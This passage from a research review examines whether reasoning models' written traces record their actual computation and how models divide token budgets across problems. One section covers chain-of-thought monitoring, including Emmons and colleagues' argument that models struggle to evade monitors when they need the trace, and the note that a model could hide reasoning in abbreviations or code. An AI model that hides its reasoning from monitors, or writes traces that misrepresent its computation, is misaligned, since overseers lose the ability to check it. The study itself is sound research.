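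They describe this as a model that keeps writing after it has settled on its answer, much like the performative reasoning on easy questions in *Reasoning Theater*. Some of their evidence for this is circular. They report that the probability barely moved in 90% of the confabulated steps, but they had defined confabulated steps by a lack of movement.

Their interventions are more informative. Replacing the text of confabulated steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting the trace at a confabulated step left accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. These results support the claim that many confabulated steps are not needed for the answer, which the truncation results in an earlier section also suggested.

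It is less clear that the mismatches occur because the model settles on an answer early and then keeps writing. A mismatch also occurs when the correct answer has appeared in the text but still has a low probability, for example because it is only one of several options under consideration. Early commitment fits poorly with Li and colleagues' report that 85% of confabulated steps occurred without what they call premature convergence, in which the probability settles on the answer at least two steps before the text gives it.

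The measure also ignores everything in the text except the final answer. A trace could record each intermediate calculation accurately and still score badly because the answer was readable in the activations a few steps before the text stated it. The comparison therefore can't show that the steps are false, only that the text gives the answer late.

### Tokens that help without a readable meaning

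Extra tokens can also improve an answer even when their text has nothing to do with the problem. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small network of 34 million parameters to decide whether any three entries in a list add to zero, counting only the last digit of each sum. The network reached 100% accuracy with a row of dots between the list and the answer. Without the dots, its accuracy fell as the lists grew to 12 entries, despite five times as many training steps.

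The dots can help because each one gives the network another position at which to calculate. At each dot, it can add a different pair of entries, and a later layer can then check for a third entry that brings the total to zero. The network learned to do this only when its training included written solutions that split the problem into independent sums. Ordinary demonstrations, in which later steps depended on earlier results, were not enough.

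Dots help with work that the network can do in parallel, but they cannot replace the written steps of a long sequential calculation. When a model writes an intermediate result, that result enters the network again at the first layer, and the next pass can build on it. A dot brings no new result back, so the number of layers still limits the longest chain of dependent steps.

Dots did not help earlier commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, but larger models have since begun to benefit without any special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) added dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and its answer. On small systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2, both large open-weight models. Scrambled sequences helped less than ordered ones on the task where the researchers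 compared the two, so the filler is not completely interchangeable.

The effect also occurs in a reasoning model that writes its own filler. Brauer and colleagues told Kimi K2.5 not to reason in words and showed it examples with filler. In the attempts where it complied, 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on the equations from 29% to 46%.

Researchers transplanted activations between two runs to test whether the network stored anything useful at the dots. Both runs contained the same row of dots, but their questions had the same form with different facts, such as a composer's age at death plus 93. Moving only the activations at 100 dots from the first run to the second raised the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th place among the second run's predictions. In 13% of cases, the second run gave the first question's answer.

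They also compared dots with written reasoning on the equations. With dots, DeepSeek-V3's activations looked like its ordinary single-pass calculation spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each intermediate value became readable in the activations just before the model wrote it. This is direct evidence that written steps can track the computation, although it comes from one task with short, uniform solutions.

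#### Traces from the wrong problem

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea by training networks on irrelevant traces. They used the maze networks from an earlier section, which learned to write a record of the A* search before giving a path. For some networks, they shuffled the training records so that each maze came with its own correct path but another maze's record. They trained networks on two kinds of maze, one without loops and one with randomly scattered walls, and later trained each network further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths.

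| Maze type and training records | Mazes solved | Correct paths with a valid record | Solved after reinforcement learning | Valid records after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops, correct records | 79.9% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| No loops, shuffled records | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Scattered walls, correct records | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Scattered walls, shuffled records | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

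The networks trained on shuffled records solved more mazes than those trained on correct ones. A network trained on paths alone solved only 10% of the mazes without loops, so training on records helped a lot even when they described the wrong maze.

It is still unclear why the records helped. The network may use the extra tokens to work on the actual maze while it writes about another one, as it would use dots. It may instead have learned from the records during training how grids and paths work in general. Testing the trained network with dots in place of the record would help distinguish these explanations. Consistency also seems to matter, because accuracy was lower when only some of the records were shuffled.

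The falling share of valid records is weaker evidence, because a single wrong operation makes a whole record invalid. A record of 3,500 tokens contains about 700 operations, so an error rate of one in a thousand would invalidate half of such records. A network whose share of valid records falls from 81% to 43% may still follow the search closely, with slightly more errors. This objection doesn't apply to the shuffled records, which were unrelated to their mazes from the start.

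### The dispute over calling it thinking

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue from these results that researchers should stop calling intermediate tokens reasoning or thinking. They accept that the tokens improve answers, but object to treating the text as an explanation that a user can read and trust. Their group at Arizona State University also ran the maze experiments, and presented the paper at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026.

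They point out that models learn from human writing, so phrases such as "aha" and "wait" may just imitate how people write while solving problems. Training usually rewards a correct answer whatever the trace contains, so it does little to keep the trace accurate. In a companion study of question answering, models fine-tuned on incorrect traces with correct answers did better than models fine-tuned on correct traces. The group also found that people were more likely to accept wrong answers when shown a trace or a summary of one.

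Kambhampati and colleagues suggest instead that a trace acts as an addition to the prompt, making a correct answer more likely whether or not a person can follow the trace. In Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compared this to mumbling words to jog one's memory. They call the idea speculative, and it doesn't yet predict which additions should work.

Their argument that "aha" cannot mark a sudden change of internal state goes too far. They reason that the next pass differs only by that one token, but each pass also uses stored activations from all the earlier tokens, and the transplant experiment shows that these activations can change the answer. An "aha" could therefore follow a real shift in what the network predicts. Researchers can test for such a shift in a particular trace with a probe, though the results in *Reasoning Theater* were mixed.

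#### When a model needs the trace

The best argument for treating the text as a record of the computation concerns problems that a model cannot solve without writing out steps. If a calculation is too long for a single pass, the text must carry its intermediate results, which gives a monitor something to detect. Brauer and colleagues attribute this argument to *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues, 2025).

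This reasoning agrees with the theoretical limit on dots. It does not guarantee that the information is in plain English, since a model could in principle use an abbreviation or a code. It also does not apply to every sentence in a trace, because a model may write fifty lines and need only the ten that contain the calculation. Emmons and colleagues therefore propose asking whether a monitor can detect what matters, rather than whether the trace is complete.

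The argument also applies to fewer tasks as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models when prevented from reasoning, including tasks that required an immediate numerical answer. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the length of task Astra could manage without a trace had grown about tenfold. The trace may be optional for any task a model can do without one, and evidence from an older model that needed the trace does not apply to the newer model.

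Another defence is that a model's account of itself can be useful even when incomplete. Mayne and colleagues (2026) argue this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, whose subtitle states that models' explanations of themselves help predict their behaviour. Davies and Bearman cite it as an outside evaluation of 18 frontier models. If an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do on a similar question, it contains information about the model. But it can do this without recording the steps of the computation, just as a person who says "I always choose the cheaper option" may predict their own choices well without knowing how they make them.

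The companies' own demonstrations do little to settle whether the written steps record the computation, because they show edited text, which cannot establish whether the original was faithful. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would, and pointed to the chain of thought released with its 2026 proof on the unit distance problem in geometry. According to the magazine, that release was a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model.

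The two sides disagree less about the evidence than about what to assume before testing. The dots and the shuffled records show that tokens can help without their readable content being necessary, but not that the readable content of an ordinary trace does nothing. In the comparison on systems of equations, that content closely tracked the network's intermediate values. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages may be interpretable, and they exempt research into how the tokens help the model from their criticism, naming the work by Bogdan and colleagues as an example. Both positions therefore allow a particular step to be called reasoning once an experiment has shown what it does.

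### Token counts and labels

Token counts remain valid when the text is unfaithful, but a change in architecture could make them a less reliable measure of computation. Davies and Bearman cite press reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs information through some of the same layers repeatedly, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. If every token went through the same number of loops, each would take more computation, but the amount per token would still be constant. If the number of loops varied, two traces of equal length could involve very different amounts of computation.

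Unlike counts, labels such as "verifying" and "exploring" depend on the content of the text, and agreement between readers is not enough to validate them. Li and colleagues gave three language models only the text of selected traces. The models largely agreed with one another, but they classified 82% of the cases as premature convergence where the measurements from activations pointed to confabulated steps. Readers can therefore agree on a label that an internal measurement does not support, although this does not prove the models wrong, because the measurements have their own problems, as explained above.

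Labels can still help predict whether an attempt is right, even if a passage labelled "backtracking" does not cause the model to reconsider anything. *ReasonOps* could partly distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same problem by the kinds of step they contained. But a claim that a model spends 40% of its tokens on verification needs a causal test, because it is about what those tokens do.

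To test whether apparent checks verify anything, an experimenter could plant a wrong result just before the point where a check usually begins. In one set of runs, the model would write its check as usual. In the other, the experimenter would replace the check with neutral text of the same length and have the model continue with the next step. If the model corrected the planted error in 60% of the runs with a check and 10% of the runs without one, the model would be using the passages for at least some verification. If the two rates were equal, the 40% would describe only how the text reads.

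## Testing whether a model decides where to spend its tokens

In Wang's terms, longer traces on hard problems show that a model registers difficulty, but not that it allocates its effort, since a model that simply works until it finishes would also write more on hard problems. In most experiments so far, working this way would have had no downside, because tokens used on one problem did not reduce the number available for the next. A stronger test gives the model a limited number of tokens to divide among several problems, or changes what it gains by writing more.

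### Exams with a shared budget

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave models exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions with one reasoning-token budget for the whole exam. The questions came from the easier part of Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics problems. The model saw all the questions at once, with the points for each and the size of the budget. It was instructed to maximise its score, with no required order. It gave its answers in a follow-up turn that did not count against the budget.

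Fan and colleagues made 50 exams of each length and reused them while varying the question order, the points and the prompt. They tested seven models: two distilled from R1, three Qwen3 models, and DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4 Pro.

To divide each trace between questions, they looked for labels such as "Q3" and assigned the text between two labels to the earlier one. A question counted as attempted if it received at least 200 tokens or came up in at least two separate passages. They inferred the solving order from the average position of each question's tokens in the trace.

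The correlations below are averages over all seven models, with questions in random order. The position correlations control for difficulty, and the difficulty correlation controls for position. The last row covers only the five smaller models, which Fan and colleagues ran themselves.

| Measure | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
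| Tokens and difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Tokens and point value | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| Solving order and position | +0.68 | +0.66 | +0.69 |
| Share of questions attempted | 80% | 61% | 40% |

The models mostly worked through the exam in order, leaving fewer tokens for later questions. V4 Flash attempted an average of 4.5 questions in ten-question exams and only 4.7 in twenty-question exams.

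To check whether the models had picked worthwhile questions, Fan and colleagues had them answer each question alone, with up to 40,960 tokens. They scored each question by dividing its points by the tokens used, or gave it zero if the answer was wrong. In one set of ten-question exams, 59% of the attempted questions were among those with the most points per token, which is what random selection would give, but 76% were among the earliest questions. About a third of the tokens went to questions that the model got wrong when it worked on them alone, though another attempt might have succeeded.

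Asking the models to plan how they would use their tokens raised the share of questions that the smaller models attempted in 20-question exams from 40% to 54%. They still worked mostly in order and gave no more weight to how many points each question was worth. The gain may also be partly an artefact, because a question counted as attempted if a model named it once in the plan and once later.

#### Changing the order and the points

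Fan and colleagues also tested exams in which easier questions were worth more. The two V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower when the hardest questions came first than when the easiest came first. Both models still tended to start at the top, where the questions were hard and worth little.

The paper concludes that models adapt little when the order and points change, but its results for the smaller models suggest otherwise. These are the correlations between solving order and position when the hardest questions came first:

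| Model | Hard questions worth more | Easy questions worth more |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55 | −0.25 |

Only the points differ between the two columns. All five models followed the printed order less closely when the valuable questions came last, and Qwen3-32B had a slight tendency to work backwards. With the easiest questions first, all five again followed the order more closely when the early questions were worth more. So these models respond to points to some extent. The response nearly disappeared when points were random, perhaps because ordering the questions by points then often conflicted with ordering them by difficulty.

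### Whether the token limit explains the pattern

Fan and colleagues say that difficulty affects effort "reactively", meaning that a model spends more tokens once it is working on a hard question but does not decide beforehand to do so. They cite the correlation between tokens and difficulty, which fell from +0.33 to +0.11 as exams grew longer. If models planned their allocation, they would expect the correlation to stay stable or strengthen. However, all the questions in these exams were worth the same, so a model that planned well but was short of tokens would have dropped the hard ones, which would also have lowered the correlation.

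A simpler explanation is that the trace reaches the limit before the model gets to the later questions. Suppose a model works strictly in order, uses a number of tokens on each question that is unrelated to its position, and reaches the limit after 4 of 5 questions or 8 of 20. The expected correlations between tokens and position are −0.50 and −0.81, both stronger than the −0.17 and −0.48 that Fan and colleagues measured. The limit could therefore produce the whole decline even if the model never cuts back on the questions it reaches. It would also weaken the link between tokens and difficulty, because unreached questions get no tokens however hard they are.

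A second experiment fits this explanation. Fan and colleagues asked four of the models to predict the output of short Python functions, with a limit of 3,000 tokens per exam. With ten functions, 56% to 88% of runs reached the limit, depending on the model, and the correlation between tokens and position averaged −0.22. With twenty functions, 96% to 100% of runs reached the limit, and the correlation was about −0.6.

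*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides further support by comparing a tight budget with a looser one. Each contest had six problems, and each budget was a share of the tokens the model used without a limit. With a 20% budget, the first problem took 20.5% to 52.9% of the output, depending on the model. With an 80% budget, it took 16.9% to 23.5%, close to an equal share of 16.7%. Most of the concentration on early problems therefore seems to come from running out of tokens.

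A model that runs out of tokens has still failed to ration them, since the prompt stated the budget. Fan and colleagues compared each exam with a version in which the model solved every question separately with an equal share of the tokens. On 5-question exams, models scored 2.6 points higher on average with the shared budget. On 20-question exams, all seven models scored lower with the shared budget, by 5.0 points on average. Some of that loss may come from having many questions in one prompt rather than from poor allocation.

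A model may also ration badly because it cannot tell how many tokens it has used. In another part of their study, Wang, Ma and colleagues let models use tools and showed them how much of an action budget remained. They compared each score with the score that the best division of the budget would have produced, calculated from the model's earlier attempts at the same problems. Claude Opus 4.8 fell no more than about 4% short of this ideal in mathematics and abstract reasoning, but it fell 11% to 37% short in programming. Without tools or a running balance, it had fallen 12% to 68% short. The balance, the tools or both may have helped. Poor tracking can't explain every failure, because with the looser budget several models often abandoned problems they had solved before.

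#### Dividing the trace by question labels

The label method can count tokens towards the wrong question. If a model compares Q5 with Q1 and then continues with Q5 without repeating its label, the rest of that work counts towards Q1. If it moves on with "the next problem", the new question may appear to receive no tokens. Both mistakes would make early questions appear to use more tokens than they did. Fan and colleagues say that the labels are reliable in most traces, but they don't report a comparison with human judgements. They also show that the solving order hardly changes if every mentioned question counts as attempted, but this tests the 200-token rule rather than the labels.

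The exam scores do not depend on this method, so they provide the strongest evidence that the models rationed their tokens badly. The V4 models scored lower when hard questions came first, and scores were also lower than with an equal split.

### Plans made in advance

A model might judge the problems well at the start and still lose track of its token use while working. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Dipta, 2026) tests the initial judgement separately. Each model first attempted every problem once. It was then shown a pool of about 30 problems and, in the main test, given a budget of half the tokens it had used on them. It had to commit to a plan that listed which problems to attempt, in what order, and with how many tokens each. Every problem was worth one point, so the test does not measure whether a model takes a problem's value into account.

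They scored the plans in two ways, using the recorded attempts rather than new runs. With advisory allocations, each problem used as many tokens as its recorded attempt had, until the budget ran out. With binding allocations, a problem earned its point only if the recorded attempt had solved it and the allocation covered that attempt's length. The full allocation was deducted from the budget whether or not the problem earned a point.

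efficiency = (plan's score − random score) / (best possible score − random score)

Across 30 configurations of 20 models and four test sets, mean efficiency was −0.60 with binding allocations. With advisory allocations it was 0.10, so the models' choice and ordering of problems was only slightly better than a random order.

The figure of −0.60 makes the model's token allocation look worse than it is. The random score always comes from advisory scoring, so a negative result does not mean that the model allocated tokens worse than chance. The recorded attempt is also a noisy target, since even a perfect estimate of a problem's average length would be too low whenever that one attempt ran long.

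Al Nazi and Dipta found better evidence that the allocations were poor. They kept each plan's problems, order and total budget but gave every selected problem an equal share of the tokens, which recovered 57% of the difference between advisory and binding scores. The models would therefore have done better with equal shares than with their own token estimates. In a separate test, the pools contained only problems that the model had already solved, and binding efficiency was still negative in 66 of 71 pools. Attempts at unsolvable problems therefore can't fully explain the negative efficiency.

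A model that forecasts its token use poorly may still control it well, just as a student may be bad at predicting how long each exam question will take but good at moving on when stuck. Fan and colleagues' exams test the ability to move on, and most models did badly on those too.

### Rewards that ignore length

If models don't plan how many tokens to use, something else must determine how long they write. Zhai and colleagues argue that training produces long traces because it rewards correct answers and ignores length. In their mathematical model, a reasoning model can advance, idle or stop at each step. An advance succeeds with probability p, and the final answer is correct if the model has made at least K successful advances when it stops. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

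Their theorem states that no policy (rule for choosing the next step) with a finite average length is optimal. To prove this, they take any such policy and change it so that it never stops before K successes. The new policy always succeeds eventually. They argue that the old one must sometimes fail, because all of its M advances fail with probability (1 − p)ᴹ.

The theorem is false as stated. To follow the new policy, a model must know how many successes it has, and a model that knows this can stop at the Kth success. It then always succeeds, after an average of K/p advances (six when K = 3 and p = 0.5). The mistake is to assume that the number of successes in M advances follows a binomial distribution, which isn't true if the model stops because it has just succeeded.

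The argument does work if the model can't tell whether it has succeeded, since another attempt then always reduces the risk of failure. But the gain soon becomes negligible. With K = 1 and p = 0.5, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 1 in 1,024. A weaker claim is also true. If reward depends only on correctness, extra text after the answer doesn't reduce the reward, so the model can use surplus tokens but doesn't have to.

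The theorem also assumes that a model never loses progress, but harmful overthinking violates this assumption. Suppose each further step corrects a wrong answer 5% of the time and makes a right one wrong 2% of the time. Accuracy then moves towards 5/(5 + 2), or 71%. A model that is right 80% of the time would lose accuracy by continuing, so even a reward that ignores length would favour stopping.

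*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* describes tasks on which longer reasoning makes models worse, for example because they shift from reasonable assumptions to spurious correlations. *Critical Thinking* (2025) finds that beyond a certain length, which depends on the model and task, more tokens are associated with lower accuracy. This correlation may arise because a model writes longer responses when it has difficulty with a problem.

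Zhai and colleagues recommend adding a length penalty to the reward. The training experiment by He and colleagues showed that such incentives affect length, whether or not the theorem holds.

### Influences on length within the model

Some evidence suggests that the expected length of a model's reasoning is partly set before it writes anything. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained a linear probe that predicts the number of reasoning tokens from the model's activations on the question alone. It also found that adjusting the strength of certain directions in the activations changes the length of the reasoning.

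This is the main evidence against a purely reactive explanation, and it comes close to the test described in the first section. But a probe could predict length from a problem's topic or format rather than from an estimate of its difficulty. The directions may also work by making the end-of-reasoning marker more or less likely. In that case, the network would have a way to control length but might not calculate how much reasoning a problem needs. The experiments mainly used Qwen models.

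The first token of a trace can also affect its length. When *Beyond the Opening* (2026) replaced that token and left the rest of the prefix unchanged, the remaining reasoning became longer or shorter. Blocking later tokens' attention to the first one reduced the difference. Some of the variation in length may therefore come from a chance choice of opening word, unless the model chooses that word according to difficulty.

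#### An early guess that triggers reflection

In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that a model forms a quick guess when it reads a question, then reflects more if its reasoning leads to a different answer. They sampled 64 immediate answers to each question to measure the guess, and compared these with the model's answer after reasoning. Reasoning traces were 21% to 43% longer on the half of the questions with the larger mismatch than on the other half. This held for three models on tests of letter counting, logic and competition mathematics.

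Hard questions could cause both bad guesses and long traces. Dang and colleagues reply that, within a task, models took about the same number of tokens to reach their first written answer regardless of the mismatch, and that the extra length came after that answer.

They also ran two experiments on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. In one, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the trace contained an answer. The text after that point became 31% to 53% shorter. Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point on the two letter-counting sets and rose on the other three. This doesn't isolate the effect of the guess, because the model also lost the question it would check its answer against.

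In the other experiment, Dang and colleagues changed the guess itself by fine-tuning the model on statements that gave right or wrong answers to letter-counting questions. They then tested it on the same questions. Compared with training on statements about other questions, wrong statements increased the average length from 356 tokens to 455, and right ones reduced it from 601 to 412. This is good evidence that an early guess affects length, though only on a very simple task.

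On AIME 2024, R1's immediate answers were right only 3% of the time, compared with 77% after reasoning. A mismatch between the immediate and reasoned answers was therefore almost no evidence that the reasoned answer was wrong, and so little reason to check it further.

### A model trained to choose

In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a model to choose how much to reason before it starts reasoning. They used reinforcement learning on MATH problems with the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The model had to use the first token of each response to select NoThink, Short or Long mode.

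During training, an answer counted as wrong if it came after 1,024 tokens in NoThink mode or 3,000 in Short mode. A correct answer earned the highest reward in NoThink mode at lengths up to about 800 tokens, in Short mode from there to about 3,000, and in Long mode beyond that. Training also discouraged the model from using one mode for every problem.

The model learned to match its choice to difficulty. On MATH500, it mostly chose NoThink for level 1 problems and Long for level 5, with a steady shift in between, although it never saw these levels during training. The savings were largest on the easiest test set:

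| Test set | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,930 | 459 | 83.1% | 78.1% |
| MATH500 | 4,743 | 2,810 | 79.6% | 78.2% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 12,266 | 10,716 | 24.8% | 24.9% |

Because the model chooses before it starts to reason, this is the clearest evidence so far that a model can decide how many tokens to use. However, the evidence comes from a single small model that may rely on shallow cues. The five-point drop on GSM8K also suggests that the model reasoned too little on some easy problems.

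An earlier version with only two modes failed on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines numbers to reach a target. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both difficulty levels, and extra tokens did not turn failed attempts into correct ones. The model soon used one mode for every problem, because choosing between them brought no benefit. Training can therefore teach a model to choose between modes only if the choice makes a difference to its results on some of the problems.

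Kassenaar and colleagues' model still treats each problem separately, so it never has to use fewer tokens on one to save them for another. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to make this tradeoff. They first learn to assess individual problems, then to divide one budget across a sequence of them.

### Developers' figures for effort settings

Commercial models also adjust their reasoning, but the developers' figures collected in *Exstill* (2026) compare effort settings rather than easy and hard problems. Raising the effort of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and took about 2.5 times as many tokens. On AIME 2026, its average answer grew from 4,600 tokens to 11,400. Anthropic reported that at medium effort, Claude Opus 4.5 matched Sonnet 4.5's best score on a software benchmark with 76% fewer output tokens.

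These figures measure how many tokens a setting uses, but not whether the model gives more of them to the problems that need them. DeepSeek's setting increased tokens by about the same factor on AIME as across all eight benchmarks. This fits Hu and Wang's finding that changing the effort setting had little effect on how closely trace length matched human response times.

Settings may not behave exactly as documented, either. In *The Price of Thinking* (2026), calls that requested high effort from Claude Sonnet 5 cost about one cent more on average than calls that left the setting out, even though high effort is the default and requesting it should make no difference.

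A developer could test whether a model adapts to difficulty by keeping the effort setting fixed, grouping problems by pass rate, and reporting how often the model skipped reasoning in each group.
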